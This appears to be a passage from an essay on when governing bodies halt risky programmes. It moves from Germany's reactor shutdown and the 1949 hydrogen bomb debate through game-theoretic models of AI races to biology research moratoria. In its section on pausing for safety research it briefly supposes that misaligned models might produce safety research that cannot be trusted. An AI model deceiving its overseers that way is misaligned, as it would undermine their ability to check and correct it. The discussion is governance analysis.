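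People in France and Britain saw the same explosions on television as Germans did, but neither government shut its reactors. Britain's chief nuclear inspector concluded that there was no need to, and France, which got about three-quarters of its electricity from nuclear power, would have found it extremely difficult. Germans may also have been more frightened. Jan Goebel, Christian Krekel and colleagues reported in 2015 that more Germans described themselves as very averse to risk after the accident than before. But that was partly because decades of campaigning had taught Germans to see a foreign accident as a warning about their own plants.

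Fear seems to explain why the halt came that week, and earlier political groundwork explains why it was possible and why it lasted. The accident raised the estimated probability of danger (*p*) somewhat, but it changed the politicians' own loss from stopping (*C*) far more. Before March, closing reactors would have meant a fight with industry and an embarrassing change of course. After the accident, keeping them open looked likely to lose more votes than closing them.

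Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated that the reactor closures had a social cost of €3–8 billion a year. Most of it came from deaths due to air pollution, because coal plants and imports replaced much of the lost electricity. An earlier version of their study estimated about 1,100 deaths a year. If a nuclear accident would do €500 billion of damage, then even at €3 billion a year the closures would be worthwhile only if the closed reactors had at least a 0.6% chance of an accident each year, or about one in 170 years. Jarvis and colleagues concluded that the risk was too low to justify the cost, which would make this a wrong stop. Their estimate is more reliable for pollution and electricity than for a rare accident, but the deaths from coal smoke, though far less visible, were at least as real as the possible deaths from a meltdown.

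Haste also caused legal trouble. German courts later ruled that the order to shut the Biblis plant was unlawful, partly because the authorities had not given its owner, RWE, a proper hearing. In 2021 the government agreed to pay four electricity companies about €2.4 billion in compensation for the phase-out.

### Afraid of two things

Merkel's ministers could fear both an accident and an election defeat, and closing the old reactors was a response to both. An AI company's directors, by contrast, might fear that a model is misaligned but also fear losing their lead, their investors or their jobs, and a halt would reduce the first danger while increasing the others. American officials faced a similar conflict in 1949, when many of them feared the Soviet Union more than they feared the hydrogen bomb.

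None of the experiments above made people choose between two fears, but some of the results suggest which would have more influence. In the survey after the September 2001 attacks, people's estimates of terrorist risks were related to whether they lived within 100 miles of the World Trade Center, but their estimates of routine risks were not (Fischhoff, Gonzalez and colleagues, *Judged Terror Risk and Proximity to the World Trade Center*, 2003). The studies of frightening messages suggest that people respond more readily to a danger when they know of an action that works. Both findings suggest that directors would respond more readily to a rival's next release than to misalignment. The release may be only weeks away, and they know they can respond by continuing the programme. Misalignment would seem closer after an incident on the company's own servers, and it would be easier to act on if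 the directors had an older model they trusted and could switch to that week.

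## Can a body stop while a rival continues?

In using the expected-loss rule, we have so far assumed that a halt removes all of the danger. If a rival is building a similar system and carries on, the halt removes only a fraction, *f*, of the danger. The governing body's expected loss is still *p* × *L* if it continues, but *C* + (1 − *f*) × *p* × *L* if it stops, because it loses *C* and still faces the rest of the danger. The body should therefore stop only if *f* × *p* × *L* is greater than *C*.

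In an earlier example, a body facing a 25% chance of losing 100 stopped because halting meant losing only 20. If halting removes only 60% of the danger, it prevents an expected loss of 15 instead of 25, so the body continues even though the evidence about its own system is the same. Researchers would have to convince it that the chance of the loss was above 33%, instead of above 20%, before it would stop.

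The value of *f* depends largely on a guess about the rival. If there is an even chance that the rival will stop too, which would remove all the danger, and the halt otherwise removes 60% of it, then *f* averages 0.8 and the two options are equal. *f* can even be negative, because stopping may increase the danger by letting a more careless rival build the system first. Executives who want to continue have an obvious reason to believe this, and a body that believes it will continue however alarming the finding is.

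The fraction also depends on who is deciding. If four companies each account for a quarter of the danger, a halt by one of them saves only about 6 in the example above. A government that can stop all four removes all the danger except what comes from abroad, although it also gives up more by stopping.

### The scientists' advice against the hydrogen bomb

After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, American officials had to guess what their rival would do next. In *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*, the historian David Holloway says the test came several years earlier than the CIA had thought probable. On 5 October Lewis Strauss, one of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear programme, proposed an intensive effort to build "the Super". This hydrogen bomb would use an atomic bomb to ignite deuterium,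 a heavy form of hydrogen. Scientists at Los Alamos had worked on the idea during and after the war without finding a workable design.

The commission consulted its scientific advisers, who met on 29 and 30 October under J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led the wartime design of the atomic bomb. They judged that a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years (General Advisory Committee, 1949). Once scientists solved the problem of ignition, they could make the explosion as large as they liked by adding cheap deuterium. A bomb that an aircraft could carry might devastate hundreds of square miles.

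None of the eight members present would endorse a high-priority programme. They wanted to hold back one weapon within a growing nuclear programme, and in the same report they asked for more nuclear material and more atomic bombs for battlefield use. The danger they described differed from misalignment, since they feared what the bomb would do if it worked as intended. But their position was similar to a safety team's, because they were the organisation's own most respected experts and were advising it not to build something.

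The members disagreed about whether American restraint should depend on Soviet restraint. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, the president of Harvard, wanted an unconditional commitment. They accepted that the Soviets might build the weapon anyway, but argued that an American programme would not deter them, and that if the Soviets used the weapon, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs. The other two members, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called the weapon "an evil thing considered in any light". They proposed that the United States invite other countries to join it in a pledge not to develop such weapons. They thought American instruments would very probably detect a test by a country that broke the pledge, even without inspectors.

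In terms of the rule, the majority argued mainly that *C* was small. If atomic bombs were enough to deter an attack, the United States would lose little by stopping, even if the Soviets continued. The majority also hoped that an American example would raise *f* by encouraging restraint. Fermi and Rabi tried to raise *f* with an agreement, and relied on detection to limit the loss if the agreement failed.

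The commissioners were also divided. Three of the five, including the chairman, David Lilienthal, recommended against developing the weapon at that time, according to the memorandum he sent to President Truman (Lilienthal, 1949, in *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949, National Security Affairs*). But all five agreed on the technical premises. They thought the bomb would probably work, would take at least three years to develop and had no peaceful use. They also thought that about ten such bombs might dangerously pollute the atmosphere, that by 1956 a programme might add little to the area American forces could destroy in retaliation, and that the Soviets could probably build one in about the same time as the Americans.

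Henry Smyth, who voted with Lilienthal, pointed out that a decision not to proceed was easier to reverse than one to go ahead at full speed. Gordon Dean, who voted with Strauss, replied that a public renunciation would give the Soviet Union a potential monopoly. But Dean and Strauss proposed first approaching the Soviets through secret diplomatic channels about controlling such weapons, and going ahead only if that failed or had no early prospect of success.

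### Truman's decision

McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, reconstructed what happened next in The New York Review of Books in 1982. Truman asked three men to advise him: Lilienthal, Secretary of State Dean Acheson, and Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson, who favoured the Super. Supporters of the weapon lobbied hard. Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, sent the president a 5,000-word brief. The Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union alone to have the weapon, and that American restraint would not stop others from developing it.

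Acheson talked to Oppenheimer and Conant but could not see why the Soviets would follow an American example. Bundy, who later became Oppenheimer's friend, wrote that neither man ever gave a solid reason for hoping they would. The Joint Chiefs' paper had persuaded Truman by 19 January 1950, before his three advisers had reported.

Their meeting with Truman on 31 January lasted seven minutes. According to Acheson's assistant, who probably heard it from Acheson, Truman asked whether the Russians could do it. Everyone nodded, and Truman said that in that case the country had no choice. Oxford University Press's blog instead reports that he asked what the hell they were waiting for. In both accounts, the meeting did not change his mind.

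In the *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950), issued that day, Truman said that work on all forms of atomic weapons would continue until there was a satisfactory plan for international control. In a letter to Lilienthal, he ordered the commission to find out whether a thermonuclear weapon was technically feasible. Acheson had recognised that if the weapon was feasible, production would quickly follow. Bundy recounts that Truman secretly ordered an all-out effort in early March, long before anyone had a workable design.

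If the assistant's account is right, Truman's question could not have settled the argument, because the bomb's opponents had already agreed that the Soviets could probably build it. They disagreed with its supporters about whether the Soviets would still build it if the United States held back, which affects *f*, and about how much harm would follow if they did, which affects *C*. Directors of an AI company who hear that a rival will build the system anyway could usefully ask the same two questions.

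Fermi, Rabi, Smyth, Dean and Strauss had all suggested some kind of approach to other governments, but Bundy found that neither the American nor the Soviet government ever asked the other whether there was an alternative to the hydrogen bomb. Because the debate was secret, no public campaign for an agreement could form. Truman also wanted to decide before news of the debate spread, which left little time to work towards an agreement.

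Truman himself probably stood to lose more from stopping than the country did. The Soviets had recently blockaded Berlin, communists had taken power in China, and Truman had more critics on the right than on the left. Bundy thought any president who renounced the weapon and then saw an apparent Soviet breakthrough would have suffered severe political damage. A president who started an arms race could at least say he had kept up with the Soviets.

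### Would the Soviet Union have held back?

Bundy concluded that Truman chose correctly between the options he was given, but that nobody gave him the best one. He thought the United States could have proposed a ban on testing thermonuclear weapons. Laboratory work could have continued under the ban, but neither side could have been confident in a bomb it had never tested, and each could have detected the other's tests from a distance. Bundy's idea built on a proposal by Fermi and Rabi, and there is no record that anyone in government asked them to elaborate on it. Bundy did not claim that Stalin would have agreed.

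Soviet evidence suggests that American restraint alone would not have stopped the Soviet programme. Holloway describes Stalin as unwilling to compromise after 1945 for fear of seeming weak. According to a summary of Holloway's book *Stalin and the Bomb* in the book catalogue Amok Dispatch, Holloway doubted that American restraint would have changed Soviet policy. Andrei Sakharov, who helped to design the Soviet hydrogen bomb and later became a dissident, wrote in his memoirs that Soviet leaders would have seen such restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness, and carried on either way. His group had started work on the weapon in 1948, well before Truman's decision.

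A test ban would have depended less on goodwill, but Stalin would still have had a reason to refuse it. The Americans would have kept far more atomic bombs than he had, and he would have had no new weapon with which to overtake them.

The physicist Herbert York, who had directed one of the two American weapons laboratories, argued for restraint without assuming that Stalin would reciprocate. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975), he asked what would have happened if the United States had held back and the Soviets had not. The Americans actually tested a 10-megaton device in November 1952. The Soviets tested an intermediate hydrogen bomb in August 1953, and one comparable to the American design only in November 1955. York calculated that if the United States had waited for the 1953 test before starting, it would still have had a comparable weapon at about the same time as the Soviets,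 even in the worst case. Its much larger stock of atomic bombs would have protected it in the meantime.

York also thought the Soviets would probably have taken longer if the 1952 explosion had not shown that such a bomb was possible. If so, an American halt would have slowed the rival programme even without an agreement.

Strauss, by contrast, thought Truman had acted just in time, and that the Soviets might not have allowed the United States to catch up. Bundy found York's technical case convincing and called Strauss's view "almost surely nonsense". York knew how far the Soviets had got in 1953, which nobody could have told Truman in January 1950. But the General Advisory Committee had said in October 1949 that atomic bombs would be an adequate reply, so that part of York's argument did not depend on hindsight.

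### When knowing more makes a race more dangerous

Economists and philosophers have used game theory to study when competitors would hold back. One of the first models of an AI race was *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In the model, each team has a level of skill and chooses how much care to take. Care slows a team down, so its progress equals its skill minus its care, and the team with the most progress builds the first powerful AI. The winner's level of care, between 0 and 1, is the probability that the AI is safe. If the AI is unsafe, everyone suffers a disaster.

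We can calculate the chance of disaster for two teams whose skills fall at random between 0 and 1, and who each think a rival's victory would be as bad as a disaster. If neither team knows either team's skill, each does best by choosing a care level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If both know both skills, the leader can take only as much care as its lead allows, because any more would let the other team overtake. The average gap between two random numbers from 0 to 1 is one third, so average care falls to one third and the chance of disaster rises to about 67%.

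Information about rivals shows teams when a race is close, and teams in a close race take fewer safety precautions. It makes the leader more careful when the gap is greater than one half, but that happens only a quarter of the time. Armstrong and colleagues also found that adding teams, or making them more hostile to one another, can increase the danger. A governing body might therefore become less willing to halt if it knew more about a rival, and more willing only if it learned that it was far ahead.

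### When a catastrophe drops out of the calculation

Tan (2026) reaches a bleaker conclusion in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. In the paper's model, two players decide when to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the intellectual work people can. The first to deploy gains almost everything and the second almost nothing, but both are ruined if the AGI is misaligned.

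Each player compares deploying first with letting the other deploy first. If the AGI has a 25% chance of causing a catastrophe whoever deploys it, and a catastrophe is a loss of 100, each player expects to lose 25 either way. If the catastrophe is ten times worse, each expects to lose 250 either way. Because the expected loss is the same in both cases, only the prize for coming first affects the choice.

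Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions in which players deploy despite expecting a bad result. This region grows as the potential catastrophe gets worse, because the expected result worsens while the incentive to deploy first stays the same. He also argues that a warning shot would not slow the race, since the prize would remain.

This follows from the rule when *f* is zero. If the rival will deploy an equally dangerous system anyway, stopping removes none of the danger, and no finding about its size can make stopping worthwhile. But when the catastrophe is large, a small increase in *f* can reverse this result. With a 25% chance of a loss of 1,000, a halt that removes 10% of the danger reduces the expected loss by 25, more than the 20 lost by stopping. A company that thinks it would be slightly more careful than its rival could use the same arithmetic to justify racing.

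A warning shot could also leave little benefit in deploying first, if it convinced both players that nobody could control the system. Tan leaves this possibility out of the model by assuming that the winner's advantage remains after the incident.

Tan proposes two remedies. One is to make a developer liable for the harm to both players, so that its own loss from an unsafe deployment would be large enough to deter it. The other is to share the winner's gains, which would make coming second less disastrous. No court could collect damages after human extinction, as Tan accepts, so liability would have to deter developers beforehand. It would deter them only if they thought a smaller disaster, after which courts still existed, was reasonably likely.

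### When a moratorium serves each side

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more hopeful result. It models two states, each of which can race towards superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) or pause. In the model, a state that pauses can still get there first, though at a disadvantage, and its AI will be safe. A state that races accepts a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure the paper bases on surveys of AI researchers.

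They find four possible situations, which they call worlds. In "Preemption", both states race. In "Safe Harmony", both pause. In "Trust", each prefers to pause if the other does but to race if the other races. In "Subversion", the leading state pauses and the weaker one races in the hope of overtaking it.

A simpler example with invented numbers shows how the size of the potential catastrophe can move two equal states from one world to another. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 25% if both race, 15% if only one races and 0% if both pause. A state that races alone gains 10, and a state that pauses alone loses 20.

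| Loss from a catastrophe | Best choice if the rival pauses | Best choice if the rival races | World |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Race (+2.5 against 0) | Race (−12.5 against −27.5) | Preemption |
| 100 | Pause (0 against −5) | Race (−25 against −35) | Trust |
| 300 | Pause (0 against −35) | Pause (−65 against −75) | Safe Harmony |

If a catastrophe would be a loss of 100, both states would be better off pausing, but each will pause only if it expects the other to. A treaty, an inspection system or even a credible promise could then lead both to pause without any new evidence about AI. If the loss would be 50, a promise would not help because each state would gain by breaking it.

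In their fuller model, Roussel and colleagues find that states pause more readily when winning brings a smaller advantage, and when nobody is sure that superintelligence is possible. States are most tempted to race when the two rivals are almost level. Roussel and colleagues argue that a moratorium is becoming more likely because people increasingly see the danger as serious, and cite open letters and polls. In one poll, 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe and controllable. But the model depends on what heads of government believe, and polls are only indirect evidence of that. The paper has not yet been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which organised a call in October 2025 to prohibit superintelligence.

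The pessimistic and hopeful models differ mainly in whether one side's choice can change the danger. In Tan's model, the rival is already racing, and the risk is the same whoever deploys first. In the model from Roussel and colleagues, a state that pauses adds no danger of its own, and its rival may pause too. An earlier model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), which Tan discusses, also allows stable cooperation if misalignment would do more harm than winning would do good. Tan attributes the difference to timing, because the players in the 2025 model choose before the race has begun.

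So a worse alignment finding could cause a halt in the hopeful models yet make no difference in Tan's. A governing body that thinks Tan's model fits its situation would learn more from evidence about its rival's plans than from another test of its own AI system.

### What players do in simulated races

Because people do not always behave as game theorists expect, some researchers have watched them play out AI races. Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, drew on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game in which participants act as the leaders of governments and technology companies and decide how to develop AI. The facilitators, who ran the sessions over four years, reported that races made the simulated world less stable. Players often negotiated international agreements, which tended to come under strain.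 Unexpected crises could change the course of a game dramatically.

That pattern resembles "Trust" more than "Preemption", since players who always gained by racing would have little reason to negotiate. But the findings are the facilitators' impressions, without a comparison group. The game's designers also decide how dangerous racing is and how much a pause helps, which in effect sets *f*, so we cannot learn its real value from the sessions. Players who halt lose nothing outside the room, whereas a chief executive might lose investors or the job. Games are better evidence of which problems people overlook, such as how to enforce an agreement once a crisis begins, than of how often a real governing body would stop.

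### Spending a lead

Some developers argue that a country with a lead in AI can use part of it to work on safety. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued this in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He thought well-enforced controls on chip exports could give the United States a lead of one or two years over China. It could use some of that time to learn how to inspect the inner workings of powerful models before building them. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) reports that in 2026 he argued for slowing progress in capabilities to provide a similar amount of time.

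On this view, *f* depends on how long the halt lasts. If a rival is six months behind, a three-month pause removes most of the danger while it lasts, because the rival cannot yet build the dangerous system. The rival gets closer as the pause continues. OpenAI's eleven-day pause in 2026 would have used up less than a tenth of a four-month lead.

The AI Futures Project, whose figures Gan uses, estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead and that its closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader halted. Catching up may take longer than the current lead because a follower usually has less computing power and cannot copy work that the leader has stopped doing.

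Gan asks whether that year would be long enough. In his model, a company divides its computing power between customers, research that makes AI more capable and research that makes it safer. The model accounts for the rival only by limiting how late the company can reach each stage of development, to a maximum of 12 months. Using the AI Futures Project's judgements, Gan assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe if the company moves at full speed through an 18-month period in which AI goes from automating software engineering to surpassing top human experts at almost everything.

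To keep the danger close to 1% a month, safety research would have to cut the final model's danger by a factor of 57, or nearly six halvings. If the company used all its computing power for safety, each halving would take about 2.9 months, so it would need roughly 17 months. It has 30 months, including 18 of normal development and 12 of permitted delay. But it also needs computing power to develop the AI, so the plan works only if safety research is reasonably productive.

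Gan proposes that the company do safety research first and then follow its original development path after a delay. Its computing power quadruples every year, so after 12 months it could repeat the original path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and devote more to safety. Even if safety research were only just productive enough for this plan to stay within both limits, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 8%. Customers would lose all the value they would otherwise have received from the company's services in the first two years, and about 13% over the full five years.

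The timing of a pause matters because a pause stops one danger but prolongs another. It stops developers from building a stronger model, which is dangerous because nobody yet knows how it will behave. But it also adds months of running existing models, which are dangerous for as long as they stay in use.

Suppose a year's pause adds a 1% risk of catastrophe for each month that the current model keeps running, and safety research during the pause halves the risk at each later step of development. If the chance of catastrophe without a pause is 75%, the pause reduces it to about 56%. But if the most dangerous steps are over and the remaining chance is 18%, the same pause raises it to about 20%. A company can avoid some of the added risk by also shutting down the model, but it then loses its customers too.

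A later pause can have advantages, since researchers may learn more from a more advanced model, and what they learn has less time to become outdated. But it cannot undo harm that has already happened, so a halt may do less good if the governing body waits for clearer evidence.

Nobody has measured how productive safety research is, and Gan's figures are only as reliable as the judgements behind them. Amodei argues that today's models make such research much more productive than it was a few years ago. That is plausible, but if those models are misaligned, researchers may not be able to trust the research the models produce.

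### Are leads overstated, and do rivals follow?

People who say that leads are overstated may mean that the leader is not very far ahead. In January 2025 Amodei estimated that a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, performed about as well as American models seven to ten months older. If the true gap is shorter than a governing body thinks, it has less time to pause before a rival catches up. They may instead mean that being ahead is worth less than people suppose, in which case less is lost by pausing. Roussel and colleagues cite work by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum that questions whether the winner of an AI race would gain a decisive advantage.

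York's account of the hydrogen bomb supports the second view, because the United States could have lost its lead in one weapon and remained well protected by another. It is unclear whether a country that fell somewhat behind in AI would have comparable protection. Its nuclear weapons might deter an attack but would not stop a rival from overtaking its economy. A single company has much less protection, since its customers can switch to a competitor's model within days.

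Rivals sometimes follow when one country stops or cuts back. On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from service abroad. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar Soviet measures eight days later, without a treaty. However, the Cold War was ending, and both countries kept large arsenals. But after President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such weapons in 1972, then secretly expanded its own programme.

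A body can stop more easily if it can detect whether its rival has stopped too. Fermi and Rabi could rely on instruments that registered distant explosions, but training an AI model produces no comparable signal. Large training runs need many specialised chips and a lot of electricity, and researchers have proposed monitoring both. Monitoring would be less useful against a rival that needed little computing power to catch up.

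An alignment finding can also change whether a rival wants to continue. Companies train their models in similar ways, so evidence of misalignment in one company's model may be a reason to suspect the others. If the company that halts keeps its evidence secret, rivals learn only that they have a chance to catch up, but if it publishes the evidence, they can test their own models for the same fault and may decide to stop for their own reasons.

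## When have halts happened, and how long did they last?

In July 1974, eleven American biologists asked scientists throughout the world to stop certain experiments with DNA. Competing laboratories stopped together. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls this the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science and states that everyone observed it. Biologists and governments have halted research several times since then. The halts differed in who ordered them, what they covered, and what had to happen before work could resume.

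### Recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have joined from different sources. By 1973 they could put a foreign gene into a bacterium and let the bacterium copy it. The bacterium was usually *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut and can swap genes with other bacteria, including some that cause disease. Scientists at a conference that year asked the National Academy of Sciences to consider the danger, and Paul Berg of Stanford University chaired the resulting committee.

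In a letter to *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) asked scientists to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. They asked scientists only to think carefully before putting ordinary animal DNA into bacteria, and other work could go on.

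Nobody had been hurt, and Berg and colleagues acknowledged that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments might never happen. So they put the burden of proof on those who wanted to proceed, whereas NASA's managers put it on the engineers who wanted to delay *Challenger*. Two of the signatories, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, had developed the technique and were giving up part of their lead over other researchers.

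Under the letter's terms, work could resume once scientists had either better evaluated the hazards or found adequate ways to stop the new molecules from spreading. Berg's committee also asked for an international meeting early in 1975. About 150 scientists, along with some lawyers, met that February at Asilomar in California.

They had not met the first alternative. The summary statement of the Asilomar Conference says that the hazards were extremely difficult to evaluate, and that little was known even about how well laboratory bacteria survive outdoors. But the participants had a promising way to meet the second, which was to breed disabled bacteria that would struggle to live outside a laboratory. They thought this might make experiments safer by many orders of magnitude. The scientists ended the pause partly because of these strains, which were still under development.

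They sorted experiments into four levels of risk and matched each level with precautions. The lowest required only wearing a laboratory coat and not eating or smoking at the bench. The highest required airlocks, showers on the way out and bacteria that rigorous tests had shown could not spread. Some experiments stayed off limits, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens.

The general pause lasted seven months. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of this research, turned the scheme into guidelines that its grant-holders had to follow. From 1978 it relaxed them as the feared hazards failed to appear, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed only ordinary precautions. In August 2026, 50 years after NIH first issued the guidelines, its *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing them with a policy for all biohazards.

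### A city council and nine citizens

On 23 June 1976, the day NIH issued its guidelines on recombinant DNA research, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a packed hearing on the subject. Harvard was planning a special laboratory for the riskier experiments, and a local newspaper had publicised the dispute over it. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, wanted a two-year ban. After a second hearing on 7 July, the council voted 5–4 for a three-month ban.

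The council probably stopped only the recombinant DNA experiments that needed the two highest of NIH's four levels of containment, as Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reports. The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA* describes a halt on all recombinant DNA research in the city, but its account is less specific.

The council also set up a review board of nine residents, including a nun and a nurse (Pharmaceutical Intelligence's *The late Cambridge Mayor Alfred Vellucci welcomed Life Sciences Labs to Cambridge*, 2016). The board could ask to see the laboratories' plans, and it heard from scientists on both sides. When the three months ran out, the council extended the halt so that the board could finish. The biologist George Wald, who opposed the laboratory, called the extension "very important but largely symbolic", and his Harvard colleague Matthew Meselson did not object to it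 (The Harvard Crimson's *Council Extends DNA Experiment Ban*). Harvard had not yet built its laboratory, so it probably lost little by waiting.

In December the board recommended letting the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines, with some extra local safeguards. The council agreed unanimously in February, and The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay* reports that even Vellucci voted in favour. The new rules took effect on 8 February 1977, seven months after the halt began.

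Lay people have rarely had this much control over a research halt. None of the nine had experiments to protect or an earlier approval to defend, which, according to research on escalation of commitment, should have made it easier for them to reject the research. After considering the evidence for several months, they approved it with conditions. This suggests that a governing body of outsiders would not necessarily ban whatever alarmed it. But the board had an easy compromise available, because NIH had just published rules that it could adopt and tighten. The halt that gave the board time to deliberate had also passed by a single vote.

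Many residents were worried about an escape from a laboratory in their own neighbourhood. A halt in one city removed most of that danger, even though the same experiments could go on elsewhere. In the terms of the previous section, *f* was close to 1 for these residents. It would not be close to 1 for an AI company's directors if any of their competitors might also create the danger.

### Altered flu viruses

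In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, but it rarely spread between people. On 20 January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause. They would not make H5N1 more transmissible between mammals or experiment with viruses that could already spread that way, but they would continue to study strains found in nature.

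The researchers wanted time for an international discussion and set no test that the research had to pass. After 60 days the discussion was far from over. A World Health Organization meeting had already backed an extension, and the pause lasted until 23 January 2013, just over a year. Even when it ended, the researchers told colleagues not to restart in countries that had not settled their rules, including the United States.

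The American government ordered the next halt itself, after a series of accidents at federal laboratories in 2014. Staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have been exposed to live anthrax, the agency also sent out a flu sample contaminated with H5N1, and forgotten vials of smallpox turned up in a storeroom. On 17 October the government suspended new funding for research expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals, although none of the accidents had involved such experiments. It asked researchers who already had funding for this work to pause voluntarily.

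The suspension affected 21 NIH projects, but the agency later let ten continue. Five concerned flu and five concerned MERS, a disease that was then causing outbreaks and had no vaccine. The suspension was to last until the government adopted a new policy. The government commissioned a study of risks and benefits, took advice and published guidance in January 2017, but NIH did not lift the suspension until 19 December 2017, after 38 months. From then on, a government panel reviewed each such project before it received funding. By 2019 the panel had approved work by Kawaoka and Fouchier.

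### The suspension that began in 2025

In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against "dangerous gain-of-function research", in which scientists give a pathogen new properties that make it more dangerous. Reason (2025) reports that the order directed the health department to suspend such experiments until there was a more permanent policy. The order allowed 120 days to write that policy, but it took 441.

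*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026) bans federal funding for research that has a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes and could do serious harm to society. These outcomes include making a pathogen more transmissible, making it resistant to treatment and recreating an extinct one. The ban applies to any pathogen, not just those on a list. A new independent body reviews work that might produce one of these outcomes. Researchers who find midway that their project may fall under the ban must stop at once and report it within 24 hours.

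According to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the government will keep the suspension in place until agencies have issued detailed guidance and the review body exists. The policy sets a deadline of 120 days for the guidance in one passage and 180 in another. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* gives mid-November 2026 as the expected implementation date, by which time the suspension would have lasted 18 months. Some of the suspended projects may never restart, because each will have to go through the new review.

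Forty projects that NIH paused in 2025 were still on hold in the summer of 2026. About half involved tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and usually responds to antibiotics, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report in *Science*. Others studied antibodies and did not directly use a pathogen.

Under this exit condition, a tuberculosis researcher can only wait for officials to finish their work. Scientists in 1974 could help end their halt sooner by designing safer bacteria, so they had a reason to work on safety while they waited. A governing body that halts an AI programme could give its researchers the same incentive by tying the restart to a safeguard they could build.

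### Mirror life

Most of the molecules of life are "handed". Proteins consist almost entirely of left-handed building blocks, and DNA of right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Nobody has made a living mirror cell, but scientists already make individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

In December 2024 Kate Adamala and 37 colleagues warned in *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural bacteria. They published a 299-page technical report with the warning. Immune systems recognise bacteria largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to notice a mirror infection. The viruses that normally kill bacteria probably could not attack a mirror bacterium either, and it might spread unchecked through people, animals and plants. The Straits Times'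 *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* reports that several members of the group had once seen mirror organisms as a long-term scientific goal, but changed their minds because of their own analysis. The group thought the capability was at least a decade away.

Scientists asked for a worldwide moratorium on research to create mirror organisms, and asked funders not to support it. Work on mirror molecules could continue. The moratorium would end only if there were convincing evidence that mirror life would not be extraordinarily dangerous, as quoted in УНІАН's *"Дзеркальні бактерії" можуть наражати на небезпеку все життя на Землі*. They did not think built-in biological safeguards would be enough, although similar safeguards had ended the 1974 pause.

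Tom Ellis, who works on synthetic genomes at Imperial College London, called the risks of mirror bacteria "very speculative" at such an early stage (The Week's *Mirror bacteria could pose major health risks*). According to KZ24's *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, British government advisers pointed out that the reversed structure that might hide a mirror bacterium from the immune system might also make it worse at infecting ordinary cells. The bacterium would also find less food in the body, though perhaps enough to grow slowly.

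By late 2026 the warning had led to much discussion and one firm rule. According to KZ24, the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers had warned that the consequences could be catastrophic, the research organisation RAND had proposed a strategy for preventing anyone from creating mirror life, and specialists had met in Singapore. The American policy of July 2026, in a footnote to its list of dangerous outcomes, prohibits federal funding for creating mirror organisms. No government had passed a law against the research, and some scientists thought a ban premature.

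So far this moratorium has been easy to keep because nobody can yet do what it forbids, so it is weak evidence about whether people would hold back once they could build a mirror cell. A laboratory working on mirror molecules can comply fully and still, over ten years, develop much of what someone else would need to build one.

### What the halts had in common

| Halt | Who decided | What stopped | What went on | Exit condition | Length |
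|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Scientists in the field | Two types of experiment | Other gene-splicing | Hazards evaluated, or spread preventable | 7 months |
| Cambridge, 1976 | City council | Riskier experiments in the city | Lower-risk experiments | Citizens' report, then local rules | 7 months |
| Bird flu, 2012 | Scientists in the field | Making H5N1 more transmissible | Study of natural strains | Time for discussion, at first 60 days | 12 months |
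| US funding, 2014 | Federal government | New money for enhancing three kinds of virus | Study of natural strains; ten exempted projects | A new federal policy | 38 months |
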